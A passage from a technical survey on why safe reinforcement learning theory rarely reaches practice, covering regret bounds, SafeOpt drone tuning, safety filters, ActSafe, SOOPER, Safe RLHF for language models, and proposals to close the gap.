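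Some assumptions behind the proofs are also far from deep RL practice. *An Incomplete Theory for RL* describes RL theory as "at odds with RL practice", mainly because of an assumption called *Bellman completeness*. An agent may be able to represent only certain sets of value estimates. As it learns, it repeatedly calculates new estimates from old ones by adding the next reward to the estimated value of what follows. Bellman completeness means that the agent can represent the new estimates exactly, whichever representable estimates it started from.

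The assumption can fail when the agent gains the ability to represent one more set of estimates, because the calculation may turn that set into something the agent can't represent. A larger neural network could therefore violate a condition that a smaller one met, although practitioners routinely make networks larger to improve them. According to the post, theorists don't know whether value-based algorithms can do without the assumption. The post sketches what a proof that they can't might look like, and says that an algorithm without the assumption would seem to need new ideas. An answer would matter a great deal to theorists, but it wouldn't directly show anyone how to train a robot.

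Mannor and Tamar are harsher, writing that no real system has small, finite sets of states and actions, that regret analysis is too pessimistic, and that the theory ignores the knowledge engineers put into an algorithm's design and settings. Shie Mannor co-wrote the 2020 regret analysis by Efroni and colleagues, so this criticism comes partly from inside the theory community. It is still opinion, and Mannor and Tamar deliberately gave no examples because they didn't want to blame anyone and assumed they had made mistakes of their own.

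### Do theoretical bounds predict which tasks are hard?

Laidlaw and colleagues tested part of this criticism. They took 67 tasks from Atari games, 55 from the procedurally generated games in Procgen, and 33 from the grid worlds in MiniGrid. All 155 were deterministic, so an action in a given state always led to the same result. A program listed every state, tens of millions of them in some tasks, and recorded the effect of every action. They could then calculate the exact optimum and the value of each theoretical bound.

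They then trained two standard deep RL algorithms, PPO and DQN, on each task for 5 million steps. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 tasks and DQN in 117. For each success, they compared the number of steps it had taken with the bounds.

Four of the bounds came from earlier theory. The *worst-case* bound depends only on the number of actions and the length of an episode. The *strategic exploration* bound also depends on the number of states, and applies to algorithms that seek out whatever they haven't tried. The *covering length* is the time an agent acting at random needs to try every action in every state. The *planning window* is the number of steps an agent has to look ahead to choose well while ignoring all later rewards.

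| Predictor of PPO's training time | Rank correlation | Typical error | Accuracy in predicting success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound | 0.24 | Factor of 72 billion | 63% |
| Covering length | 0.35 | Factor of 6.3 million | 72% |
| Planning window | 0.69 | Factor of 110,000 | 75% |
| Strategic exploration | 0.26 | Factor of 20 | 67% |
| Effective horizon (new) | 0.81 | Factor of 31 | 86% |
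| DQN's actual training time | 0.77 | Factor of 2.3 | 85% |

The correlation measures how well each predictor ranks the tasks that PPO solved, from easy to hard. The last column covers all 155 tasks. PPO solved 61% of them, so always guessing "success" would do almost as well as the worst-case bound.

The strategic exploration bound is the one most similar to the regret bounds in safe RL, because both concern algorithms that explore deliberately. It was usually within a factor of 20 of the true number but did not distinguish easy tasks from hard ones well. Laidlaw and colleagues expected this, because PPO and DQN explore at random. The bounds hold for the algorithms they describe, but they don't help much in predicting where deep RL will work.

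The *effective horizon*, a measure that Laidlaw and colleagues devised, predicted better. They had noticed that in about two thirds of the 155 tasks, the action that earns the most on average when the agent plays at random afterwards is also the best action for an expert. PPO solved 80 of the 104 tasks with this property, but only 15 of the 51 without it.

Laidlaw and colleagues turned this observation into a simple algorithm, GORP. At each point in the episode, GORP tries every sequence of the next $k$ actions, finishes the episode at random $m$ times for each sequence, and averages the rewards. It fixes the first action of the best sequence and moves on to the next step. With $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, the total number of steps is

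$$H^2 A^{k} m = H^2 A^{H_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad H_{\text{eff}} = k + \log_A m$$

where $H_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective horizon for the best choice of $k$ and $m$.

On the branching path with a point for every correct turn, a correct first turn followed by random play earns almost two points on average, and a wrong first turn earns nothing. A few random attempts are enough to tell the two turns apart, so the effective horizon is short. If the only reward is at the end of one route, random play after a correct first turn reaches it about once in 500,000 attempts, and the effective horizon is close to the full 20 steps. The effective horizon therefore distinguishes two tasks that have the same size-based bound.

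For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the worst-case bound is about $10^{25}$ training steps, while PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million. Laidlaw and colleagues calculated an effective horizon of at most 10.2, which gives a bound of about 180 million. That is still more than a hundred times what PPO and DQN needed, but close enough to be of some use.

Laidlaw and colleagues developed the effective horizon by studying the same 155 tasks, which gave it an advantage in this comparison. When they tested how well it predicted the effect of adding intermediate rewards to the grid worlds, it ranked the effects on PPO better than the planning window did (a correlation of 0.48 against 0.20) but the effects on DQN worse (0.35 against 0.70). The effective horizon also can't account for generalization, in which an agent applies what it learned in one state to similar ones.

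The study used deterministic tasks without cost limits, so it didn't test any theorem from safe RL. But the regret bound for OptCMDP has the same weakness as the older bounds. It depends on the number of states, actions and steps, and on how many states can follow an action, but not on where the rewards and dangers are. Two CMDPs of the same size get the same bound even if one is far easier to learn.

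### What an Atari score measures

Castro's *Formalism-Implementation Gap* covers the deep RL side of the problem. Deep RL researchers describe their algorithms in terms of MDPs, but the tasks they run often aren't MDPs from the agent's point of view.

A single image from an Atari game isn't a full MDP state, since a picture of a ball doesn't show which way it is moving. Researchers usually deal with this by giving the agent the last four images it received and repeating each action for four frames. Castro shows that changing either number can greatly affect the score, which suggests that the images are only partial observations of the state.

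The agent may not see the true reward either. Researchers commonly clip every Atari reward to between −1 and 1, which makes learning more stable but prevents the agent from distinguishing 1 point from 1,000. If they clipped a safety cost the same way, a scratch and a wreck could look the same to the agent, and a theorem about the original CMDP would then not apply to what the agent learned.

The training objective can also differ from the reported score. Most agents learn to maximize discounted reward, which gives less weight to later rewards, but researchers report the undiscounted total. Similarly, Ray and colleagues measured undiscounted costs when they tested CPO, whose guarantee is about discounted costs.

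Rankings based on these scores are fragile. Castro compared DQN with Rainbow on different subsets of the Atari games and found that the ranking could change dramatically with the choice of games. An earlier study that Castro co-wrote found that the ranking can also depend on how long the algorithms are trained. An algorithm's settings often matter more than its mathematical properties. In 2021, Obando-Ceron and Castro significantly improved DQN just by replacing the standard routine that adjusts the network's weights.

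It is hard for a theorist to learn from a deep RL result because a new algorithm's higher score could come from the idea in the paper, the settings, the choice of games or the way the software ends an episode. Castro blames a preference for demonstrating performance over understanding how agents learn, and recommends that researchers state exactly how their benchmark corresponds to an MDP. That would also let a theorist check whether the benchmark satisfies the assumptions of a proof.

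### Why alignment researchers looked elsewhere

AI alignment researchers study how to make AI systems act as their users intend. Many of them were working on a different problem from the one that algorithms with safety guarantees address. In 2019, Ray and colleagues described these researchers' objection to constrained RL, which is that somebody still has to write down the cost function, and a mistake in it can make the agent unsafe. On this view, constrained RL is "simply moving the alignment problem around instead of solving it".

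Suppose the robot beside the cliff shares the path with other robots. Its designer counts the robot's own falls as a cost but forgets to count the robots it pushes over the edge. A correct proof could then guarantee that the robot's cost stays at zero even while it pushes others off the cliff.

Ray and colleagues don't say who made this objection or how many people shared it, but it fits the research they describe. In one mainstream line of AI safety work, researchers tried to learn objectives from human data, for example by asking people which of two behaviours they preferred. Other researchers penalized unintended side effects. Most of this work was meant to remove the need for handwritten safety rules, which the researchers thought would always leave something out.

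Ray and colleagues replied that constraints are compatible with learning from people, because a method that learns a reward function from human judgements can learn a cost function the same way. They also suggested that separating what an agent should do from what it shouldn't would make safety rules easier to learn and reuse. For example, a rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product is of little help with another. They presented these benefits as conjectures, and their 2019 experiments used cost functions written by hand.

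The reply is a good defence of keeping costs separate from rewards, but it helps theorists less, because a guarantee about a learned cost function covers only the costs that function captures. If the limit is 0.05 falls per crossing and the learned function detects only half of all falls, an algorithm can meet the limit while the robot falls once in ten crossings. Someone who accepts the argument might reasonably combine a learned cost with a Lagrangian method, but would have less reason to use a slow algorithm for its proof.

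Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, which needs a mentor but no list of possible disasters, avoids part of the objection.

### The case for theorems without code

Theorists can reply that they never meant anyone to run some of these algorithms, which may serve only to prove that a goal is achievable. Chi and colleagues make a similar argument for a common idealization, in which the learner can request the outcome of any action in any state. On the cliff, it could find out what happens at the edge without going there. The researchers say that studying this easier setting helps to identify basic design principles, sets a standard for judging practical algorithms, and shows what no algorithm can do, and that these insights might lead to more practical methods.

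Impossibility results are the best support for this defence. Plaut and colleagues' example of the two buttons shows that an agent can't avoid an irreversible mistake without outside information. No experiment could establish that, because an experiment can only show that the algorithms people tried have failed. With this result, an engineer can stop looking for an algorithm that needs no prior knowledge and decide what knowledge to supply.

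Researchers can also use ideas from a proof without using the original algorithm. For example, Wendl and colleagues built on assumptions from the 2017 paper by Berkenkamp and colleagues without running its method. Tessler claims more broadly that practitioners often get better results when they correct their methods on theoretical grounds, but cites only one paper in support.

Another argument is that nobody can tell in advance which research will be useful. Castro uses it to defend research on video games, pointing out that large language models build on decades of academic work done without that application in mind. The same argument applies to research on regret bounds. But it could justify almost any research, so it doesn't help researchers choose between proving another theorem and testing an old one for the first time.

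The defence is less convincing for a paper that slightly improves the bound of an algorithm that is already far too slow to run. Such a paper may contain a new proof technique that later proves useful, but the better bound alone makes little difference to someone working with a robot. Even Mannor and Tamar don't object to theory about small, finite models, but they ask theorists to explain how the work could eventually help with a real problem.

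None of this is a reason against running a small experiment as well. While examining their 155 tasks, Laidlaw and colleagues noticed that the best action under random play is often the best action overall. They then built a theory around that observation.

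## Which theoretical ideas reached working systems, and what changed on the way?

Laidlaw and colleagues started with an experiment and then developed a theory, but a few ideas in safe RL began as proofs and were later applied to a drone, a race car or a language model. In most cases, somebody had to change the algorithm to make it run, and the original proof doesn't cover the changed version.

### Tuning a drone with SafeOpt

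Many robots run on a standard controller with a few adjustable numbers, called gains, which somebody has to tune on the real machine. *Bayesian optimization* automates the tuning. It usually fits a Gaussian process to the results so far and uses that model to choose the next setting to test. It often chooses settings far from any it has tried because those tests provide the most information, but some of those settings cause a crash on a real machine.

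Sui, Gotovos, Burdick and Krause designed SafeOpt in 2015 to tune a system without testing unsafe settings. The user supplies a minimum level of performance and one or more settings known to be safe. A Gaussian process gives every setting a range that contains its true performance with high probability. SafeOpt also needs a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast performance can change as the settings change. If the bottom of the range for one setting is well above the minimum, that setting's close neighbours must be above the minimum too, so SafeOpt may test them. With high probability, it never tests an unsafe setting and eventually finds the best setting it can reach safely.

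Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) were the first to run SafeOpt on a real robot, in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*. They tuned two gains of a small commercial quadrotor, which had to move one metre sideways in each five-second test. SafeOpt could choose from 10,000 combinations of gains, and the team deliberately included some that were certain to cause a crash. Starting from a stable but poor controller, SafeOpt found a fast, smooth one within 30 tests, or two and a half minutes of measured flight. None of the tested combinations fell below the required minimum performance. Ordinary Bayesian optimization would have begun with a combination that made the drone unstable.

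To get this result, Berkenkamp and colleagues simplified the algorithm. They dropped the Lipschitz constant, which would have been one more number to tune, and relied on the Gaussian process alone. Their program may test a setting $a$ if

$$\mu(a) - \beta\,\sigma(a) \ge J_{\min}$$

where $\mu(a)$ is the predicted performance, $\sigma(a)$ is the standard deviation of that prediction, and $J_{\min}$ is the minimum. In the theory, a formula determines $\beta$. The team set it to 2.

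They also used performance as a stand-in for safety, reasoning that an unstable drone will score badly if the test is long enough. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig soon removed this limitation in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) by extending the theory to safety limits separate from performance. They tested that version on a quadrotor too, and used what it had learned at one flying speed to tune the controller safely for others.

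### Does SafeOpt's proof still apply?

In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) report that, as far as they know, every earlier implementation of a SafeOpt-type algorithm replaced the theoretical value of $\beta$ with a rule of thumb, usually 2 or another constant. They conclude that this substitution removes all the theoretical safety guarantees. In their simulations, the true performance sometimes fell well outside the range calculated with the rule of thumb, even on fairly easy problems.

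Putting a valid $\beta$ back is no longer difficult, because a newer formula gives ranges only slightly wider than the usual ones, and Fiedler and colleagues report that SafeOpt performs well with it. But the formula requires an upper bound on the *norm* of the performance function, which measures how complicated the function is. They argue that nobody can currently derive such a bound from what engineers know about a machine. Guessing the bound is risky. In the longer paper behind this work, *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), a bound that was too low led to unsafe tests, while one that is much too high can leave the algorithm stuck at its starting point.

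Their own algorithm, LoSBO, brings back the Lipschitz constant that the drone team had removed. Suppose a test of setting $a$ gives the result $y$, the measurement error is at most $E$, and performance changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the gains. Another setting $a'$ is then safe if

$$y - E - L\,\lVert a - a'\rVert \ge J_{\min}$$

If the first setting gives a result of 10 with an error of at most 1, the minimum is 4 and $L = 50$, the program may test any setting within 0.1 of the first. It still uses the Gaussian process to choose among these settings, but an inaccurate Gaussian process can only slow the search. Engineers can sometimes get $L$ from physics or a detailed simulation, but if $L$ is too low, this guarantee fails too.

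*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead estimates the norm from the test results and proves that the complete algorithm is safe with high probability. Theorists have therefore gone back to fix a method that people were already using.

People outside the original team have used SafeOpt. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) cites several applications, including Cooper and Netoff's 2022 research on deep brain stimulation and the tuning of a room's temperature controller. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews 110 studies that used Bayesian optimization to tune real hardware, and it credits the quadrotor paper with introducing the safe version to control and robotics. Engineers had been using the ordinary version on robots since 2007, so SafeOpt gave them a safer form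 of a tool they already knew.

### Keeping the number of settings small

If each gain can take 100 values, two gains have 10,000 possible combinations and ten have $10^{20}$. Having to keep track of the safe settings restricts these methods to simple controllers with few parameters, according to As and colleagues, while a neural network can have millions.

Controller tuning suits SafeOpt because engineers have already done the difficult design work. According to Schoellig and colleagues, tuning typically means adjusting between a few and several tens of numbers, and the controller's structure contains much of what engineers know about the machine. In their example, ordinary Bayesian optimization needs five tests to find a nearly optimal value for one gain in a controller that balances a pole on a cart.

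The same trick can also be applied to a large neural network. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) first trains a policy entirely on recorded data. At the start of each episode, the user gives this policy a target reward and a target cost. The policy doesn't always hit these targets, and in some tasks its real cost is higher than the target. The method therefore keeps the network fixed and uses Gaussian processes to cautiously adjust only the two targets on the real task.

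Wachi and colleagues prove that this is safe with high probability, but the proof requires the environment to be nearly deterministic and the recordings to include episodes close to the targets. Four of the five authors worked at LY Corporation, a Japanese internet company. Company researchers are evidently interested in the idea, but a paper doesn't show that the company uses it in a product.

### Safety filters on real machines

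Alshiekh and colleagues' shields provide a hard safety guarantee, but they require a finite description of the machine's surroundings. Control researchers wanted the same guarantee for machines that move continuously.

One result was the *predictive safety filter* of Wabersich and Zeilinger. When the agent requests action $a$, the filter looks for a short sequence of actions $u_0, \dots, u_{N-1}$ that solves

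$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \lVert u_0 - a\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{k+1} = f(x_k,u_k),\;\; x_k \text{ safe},\;\; x_N \in \mathcal{S}$$

Here $x_k$ is the predicted state after $k$ steps, $f$ is the model, and $\mathcal{S}$ is a small set of states in which the machine can remain safely, such as standing still. The machine carries out $u_0$, which is the requested action if that is safe. If the filter can't find a new plan at the next step, the machine follows the rest of the previous plan into $\mathcal{S}$. Nobody has to work out the full set of safe states in advance, which was the main obstacle for larger machines.

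In 2021, Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues put a filter of this kind on a miniature race car. It kept the car on the track during aggressive driving, whether the car was steered by a person or by a neural network trained to imitate a driver. Schoellig and colleagues also cite work that includes a filter in the training of quadrotors. They list autonomous driving and racing among the applications of learning-based control, but the list isn't limited to systems that use a filter.

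The proof carries over to real machines better than SafeOpt's does, because an engineer can replace the agent with a newer one and keep the filter. As with any filter, the model $f$ must still allow for its differences from a real car.

*Sampling-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* points out that adding a filter also removes any guarantee that the learning algorithm will converge. Similarly, As and colleagues warn that filters can make exploration arbitrarily bad. In a demonstration by Schoellig and colleagues, however, an agent learning to swing up a pole on a cart needed fewer attempts with a filter than without one, perhaps because the filter kept it away from useless situations. When Wendl and colleagues gave a simulated robot a backup policy that only applied the brakes, the robot stayed within its cost limit but learned more slowly than with a backup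 policy that could already do a similar task.

Speed is another constraint, because methods like this have to solve an optimization problem at every step, as Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*. For a race car that receives 60 commands a second, that leaves less than 17 milliseconds for each one. Eisele, Frauenknecht and Solowjow (2026), in *Dyna-style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, say that filters are also poorly suited to machines that are too complicated to model by hand. They instead learn the filter from data along with the policy. This requires much less expert knowledge, but the protection then depends on how accurate the learned model is.

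### ActSafe and the problem of the first 200,000 steps

A group at ETH Zurich has spent several years adapting the optimism and pessimism of tabular regret algorithms to robots by replacing visit counts with a learned model of how the robot moves.

In ActSafe, the agent spends a fixed number of episodes exploring situations in which its model is uncertain. It uses only policies whose expected cost stays within the limit under every plausible version of the model, and more policies qualify as the model improves. After these episodes, the agent stops exploring and maximizes reward. As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy it uses is within the limit and the final one is nearly optimal. They believe this was the first such result for model-based RL with continuous states and actions.

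The number of exploration episodes in the theorem grows at least with the sixth power of the episode's length, so doubling the length multiplies the number by at least 64. The exact algorithm is also hard to run, because finding the worst plausible model is a separate optimization problem. The practical variant therefore adds a penalty wherever the model is uncertain. For tasks with camera images, it also replaces the Gaussian process with an *ensemble*, a group of neural networks trained on the same prediction task, and treats a prediction as uncertain where the networks disagree.

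The theorem guarantees safety from the first episode, but an untrained ensemble cannot predict which actions are dangerous. In their experiments, As and colleagues therefore let the agent act for 200,000 steps before requiring it to be safe, and gave the competing algorithms the same head start. These steps made up less than 5% of the total, and they describe them as data that could be collected under supervision.

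ActSafe with Gaussian processes incurred no cost while learning to control a pendulum and a cart with a pole, but a version without pessimism incurred some. In camera-based tasks from Safety Gym, the practical variant broke the limit much less than its competitors, including CPO, and earned slightly less reward than the best of them. It exceeded the limit once in a harder version of these tasks with rare rewards.

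### How SOOPER decides when to switch

A more recent algorithm from the same group, SOOPER, doesn't need the unsafe head start because it begins with a cautious policy. The agent tries a bolder policy and returns control to the cautious one when the risk becomes too high. At every step $t$, the program makes the following calculation.

1. It adds up the cost so far in the episode, giving slightly less weight to later steps.
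2. The bolder policy proposes an action $a_t$.
3. The program estimates the cost $Q$ of taking that action and then following the cautious policy for the rest of the episode. The estimate is deliberately too high.
4. It compares the total with the limit $d$:

$$\sum_{\tau<t}\gamma^{\tau}c_\tau \;+\; \gamma^{t}\,Q(s_t,a_t) \;<\; d$$

If the total is below the limit, the robot takes the proposed action. Otherwise, the cautious policy chooses the action.

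Suppose the cost limit for a race car is 5, and ignore the discount $\gamma$. The car has accumulated a cost of 2 when the bolder policy proposes driving between two obstacles. The program estimates that doing this and then driving cautiously would add 2.5, for a total of 4.5, so it allows the action. Later, the accumulated cost is 3 and the estimate for the next action is 2.2. The total would be 5.2, so the cautious policy takes over. After any action the program allows, the cautious policy can finish the episode within the limit.

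The bolder policy trains on episodes generated by the learned model. If an action would cause a switch to the cautious policy, the episode ends and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would still have collected. The agent learns to avoid switches whenever it can safely do better. Ending episodes this way turns the problem into an ordinary MDP without a cost limit, so Wendl and colleagues can use standard deep RL software. When they removed the early endings, the agent kept incurring high costs in two tasks.

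The proof and the experiments differ in several respects.

| | In the proof | In the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Model of the robot | Error bars contain the true behaviour with high probability | An ensemble of neural networks, with disagreement as the measure of uncertainty |
| Extra cost for uncertainty | Given by a formula | A setting that the team could vary |
| Cautious policy | Safe under every plausible model, and no more costly than the best policy from any state | Trained in a varied simulator or on recordings, with a penalty for uncertainty |
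| Bolder policy | The exact best policy for the learned model | The result of a fixed number of training updates |
| Cost | Discounted | Undiscounted |

The formula for the extra cost shows why a programmer might prefer to choose a value. It multiplies the model's uncertainty by

$$\lambda = \bar{C}\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{(1+\sqrt{n})\,\beta}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar{C}$ is at least the largest possible cost of one step, $n$ is the number of state variables, $\beta$ is the width of the error bars, and $\sigma$ is the size of the random noise. With $\bar{C}=1$, $\gamma=0.99$, nine state variables, $\beta=2$ and $\sigma=0.1$, the multiplier is 7,920. An uncertainty of just 0.001 would then add about 8 to the estimated cost of every step. With a limit of 25, the estimate would pass the limit within four steps, and the robot would hardly ever leave the cautious policy.

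### SOOPER's results

Wendl and colleagues tested the neural-network version of SOOPER on five simulated tasks, with five runs of each. They trained the cautious policy on a robot with slightly different physics, such as weaker motors or a longer pole, and then let each algorithm continue learning with the true physics. SAILR, CRPO and the Lagrangian method all started from the same cautious policy as SOOPER. SOOPER's average cost stayed within the limit throughout training in all five tasks. In each task, its reward roughly matched or exceeded that of every competitor that also stayed within the limit.

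SOOPER also stayed within the limit when the team randomly disturbed every action by up to a quarter of its maximum size. The proof assumes a simpler kind of noise, so this result is evidence about a case the proof doesn't cover.

The real race car had to reach a goal behind three tyres. After training on the track, it earned roughly twice the reward of the cautious policy trained in the simulator and stayed within the cost limit in all five runs. In another experiment, the team trained the cautious policy on about ten minutes of recorded driving instead of in the simulator, and the car again improved without exceeding the limit.

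Five runs are weak evidence for a high-probability guarantee, since an algorithm that exceeded its limit in 45% of runs would still have a 5% chance of staying within it in all five. The limit also applies to the expected total cost, which for the car depends on the energy of its collisions, so a car could touch a tyre and still count as safe. Wendl and colleagues leave guarantees about particular states for future work.

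### Sampling possible worlds

Sampling-Based Safe RL, from May 2026, tries to prove guarantees for an algorithm that people can run. Vignola and colleagues observe that earlier methods lose their guarantees by approximating the worst plausible model with heuristics. Their criticism covers ActSafe, which two of them, Yarden As and Andreas Krause, also co-wrote.

The new algorithm draws $M$ random models of the robot from a Gaussian process and accepts a policy only if its cost is within a slightly stricter limit in every one of them. If at least one sampled model is very close to the truth, the policy is safe on the real robot as well. The theorem gives the number of models that makes this likely enough:

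$$M \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log\!\big(1 - e^{-n(B^2/2+\phi)}\big)}$$

$\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure, and $n$ is again the number of state variables. $B$ is the same kind of norm bound that was a problem for SafeOpt, and $\phi$ grows as the required match gets closer. With $\delta$ at 1%, $B=2$ and $\phi=3$, a pendulum with two state variables needs about 100,000 models, and a cart with a pole, which has four state variables, needs 2.2 billion. The real $\phi$ may be much larger, because the permitted mismatch shrinks with the square of the episode's length.

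Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the number of models can be large but report that far fewer were enough in practice. With Gaussian processes, their algorithm stayed within the limit in every episode on both the pendulum and the cart, while a version that checked only the average model did not. For the race car, which the agent observed through 45 numbers, they again used an ensemble of neural networks. The car improved on its starting policy and stayed within the limit, but in only three runs.

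The theorem is closer to the program here than in ActSafe, because the program does check a policy against several models. But a programmer who wants the guarantee still has to supply $B$ and draw the full number of models in the theorem.

### Cost limits for language models

Researchers have also used CMDPs to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a *reward model* learns to predict which they prefer, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. A single score has to cover both helpfulness and harm, so it has the same problem as the fixed penalty on the cliff.

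Safe RLHF, which a team at Peking University introduced in 2023, asks people to judge the two separately. One network learns a reward $R$ for helpfulness, and another learns a cost $\hat C$ that is above zero for harmful responses. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the aim is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[\hat C(x,y)\big] \le 0$$

The Lagrangian method then adjusts the weight on cost, as it did for the robot. The cost function is learned, as Ray and colleagues had suggested. The Peking team trained a 7-billion-parameter language model in three rounds, and human raters judged the result more helpful and less harmful. Several members of the team also built OmniSafe, so they knew Lagrangian methods well.

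The average can hide harmful responses. If one prompt gets an overcautious refusal with a cost of −3 and another gets a harmful answer with a cost of 2, the average is −0.5 and the model meets the limit. This is the same cancelling of errors that theorists had noticed in regret bounds. *Rectified Policy Optimization* (RePO), which Peng and colleagues published in 2025, deals with it in much the same way as the strict measure of violation, by counting only costs above the limit:

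$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\,\hat C(x,y)\}\big]$$

In the example, this gives 1 instead of −0.5, so training still pushes against the harmful answer. Peng and colleagues report that RePO made language models safer than strong competing methods did.

Honghao Wei, who co-wrote RePO, worked on regret theory before turning to language models. Wei's earlier algorithm, Triple-Q, is proven to have slowly growing regret and zero constraint violation. It keeps a running total of past violations, which plays a role similar to the Lagrangian weight. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Trustworthy AI* (Wei, 2026), a summary of this research, lists RePO among the directions that connect theory to practice.

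The tabular proofs don't cover neural networks, so they don't apply to language models. Even a perfect solution would limit only the predicted cost $\hat C$, and training can widen the gap between predicted and real harm. Suppose 10% of a model's responses are harmful and the cost network recognizes nine tenths of them. Training can remove those, but the harmful responses it misses, 1% of the total, have no predicted cost. If some of them also seem helpful, training makes them more common. An error rate measured for the cost network before training may therefore be much too low afterwards.

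The limit also holds only for the prompts used in training, and people who want a harmful answer will write different ones. Because $\hat C$ is based on raters' judgements of text, it can't measure harm that a rater wouldn't notice, such as a plausible but dangerous mistake in medical advice.

### What the four routes have in common

| Idea | What the original proof needs | What ran | Does that proof cover it? |
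|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Bayesian optimization | Valid error bars and a Lipschitz constant | Two drone gains, with error bars set by a rule of thumb | No, but later variants have proofs of their own |
| Safety filters | A model that covers the real machine | Filters on a miniature car and on quadrotors | Yes, if the model does cover it |
| Optimism and pessimism | Valid error bars and an exact worst case | Ensembles of neural networks with a penalty for uncertainty | No |
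| CMDPs with a Lagrangian method | The true cost, and usually a table of states | Language models with a learned cost | No |

In all four cases, people could add the idea to something they already had. SafeOpt tunes an existing controller, a filter works with any learning algorithm, SOOPER improves an existing policy, and Safe RLHF adds a second network and one adjustable weight to a standard training method. OptCMDP, by contrast, replaces the whole learning procedure with a linear programme.

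The teams were also willing to give up the proof's constants, which were its most burdensome part. They kept the rule that the proof had justified, such as testing only settings whose pessimistic estimate is acceptable, but replaced the constants with values that worked. As a result, a user can no longer calculate the risk and has to measure it.

The same people often did both the theory and the engineering. Krause co-wrote the original SafeOpt paper, the quadrotor paper and all three papers on learned models. Wabersich worked on both the theory of predictive filters and the race car, and Wei on both Triple-Q and RePO. Safe RLHF is the main exception, since it borrowed a general method that theorists had studied for decades. An algorithm's inventors have an advantage when it needs changes before it can run, because they know which parts of the proof matter for safety and which only make the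 mathematics work.

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause also worked together on the 2017 algorithm that learns a pendulum's region of attraction. Like their version of SafeOpt, it had a proof, a practical variant and public code, but it hasn't spread in the same way, so having the right people isn't enough. One likely reason is that SafeOpt searches a list of possible gains, which stays short even if the machine is complicated, whereas the 2017 algorithm searches a grid of states that grows with every joint.

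## What would have closed the gap?

Each proposed remedy addresses a different obstacle, and each would have left some algorithms unimplemented or untested. Even public code and a team that knows both theory and robots are not enough for every algorithm.

| Remedy | Obstacle it would remove | An algorithm it would not have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Code requirements at conferences | Authors keep their programs to themselves | OptCMDP, for which there was probably no program to release |
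| A small program written with the proof | Nobody knows how the algorithm behaves on even a tiny problem | SafeMDP, which already has documented code and an example |
| Credit for replications and negative results | Testing another team's algorithm earns a researcher little | Cohen and Hutter's idealized agent, which needs intractable calculations |
| A list of every constant the user must supply | Users can't tell what the guarantee will cost them | OptPess-LP, which would still wait 18 trillion crossings on the cliff |
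| Joint teams and workshops | Theorists and experimenters work on different problems | The 2017 region-of-attraction algorithm, which had a joint team |
| AI coding agents | Programming takes time | SafeOpt with valid error bars, which needs a bound that engineers can't derive |

### Requiring authors to release code

The best precedent for a rule on sharing code is the NeurIPS checklist, which probably explains part of the 2019 jump in shared code. Zhou and colleagues recommended that robotics and control conferences copy it, starting with a sentence in the call for papers and a field for links on the submission site. They favoured the soft NeurIPS version, which encourages authors to share code but makes allowances for those who can't.

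Released code is often incomplete, though. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used an AI system to compare 100 randomly chosen empirical papers with their software. The system retrieved code for 87 of the papers, but there were only 8 for which it found the code behind every result it traced. Eleven researchers checked 120 of the discrepancies it reported and judged 10% of them wrong or trivial. That supports the individual findings, but 8 could still be too low if the system overlooked some files.

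Running the code is harder still. SAI, co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, examined all 168 papers that ICML 2026 selected for talks. According to the Chinese outlet 机器之心 in *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), 104 of them had open code. SAI completed 105 reproductions, but more than 80% of a paper's claims held up in only eight. The median cost of fully reproducing one paper was about $8,900.

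Rerunning a tabular algorithm on a ten-state grid takes almost no compute, so a theory conference could check its authors' code far more easily than ICML could. But many of its authors have no code. If a code requirement applied only to papers with experiments, as the NeurIPS checklist did, a paper like the one by Efroni and colleagues would pass without code. If it applied to every paper, it would need exceptions for impossibility results and for algorithms that no computer could run.

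### A small program written with the proof

A theory conference could ask for a short program whenever a paper proposes an algorithm that can run on a small problem. The program would show how the algorithm behaves with the constants from the theorem. The algorithm wouldn't have to outperform existing ones.

Müller and colleagues set a good precedent with their five-state experiment, which showed that the settings from their theorem work too slowly to be useful. Schoellig and colleagues do something similar for teaching by sharing runnable examples with their review of learning-based control.

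For OptPess-LP, such a program would have repeated the safe starting policy until the authors gave up waiting. They could then have reported the delay, looked for a smaller bonus, or explained why the theorem mattered anyway. But nobody has compared theory papers that include small programs with similar papers that don't, so we don't know whether the programs lead to more use.

### Credit for replications and failures

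Replications have gained some status. In 2026 NeurIPS made the ML Reproducibility Challenge (*MLRC 2026*, 2026) an official track, with talks and posters in Sydney on December 10. The track accepted 16 papers, all of which had already passed journal review.

One of them is a replication of FairDICE, an algorithm that learns from recorded behaviour and tries to balance several rewards fairly. FairDICE isn't a safe RL algorithm, but it also combines theory with practical code. *[Re] FairDICE* (Adema, Galliamov and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the theoretical claims held up, but that the program for continuous environments ran a different algorithm from the one in the theory, a mismatch that a proof can't reveal.

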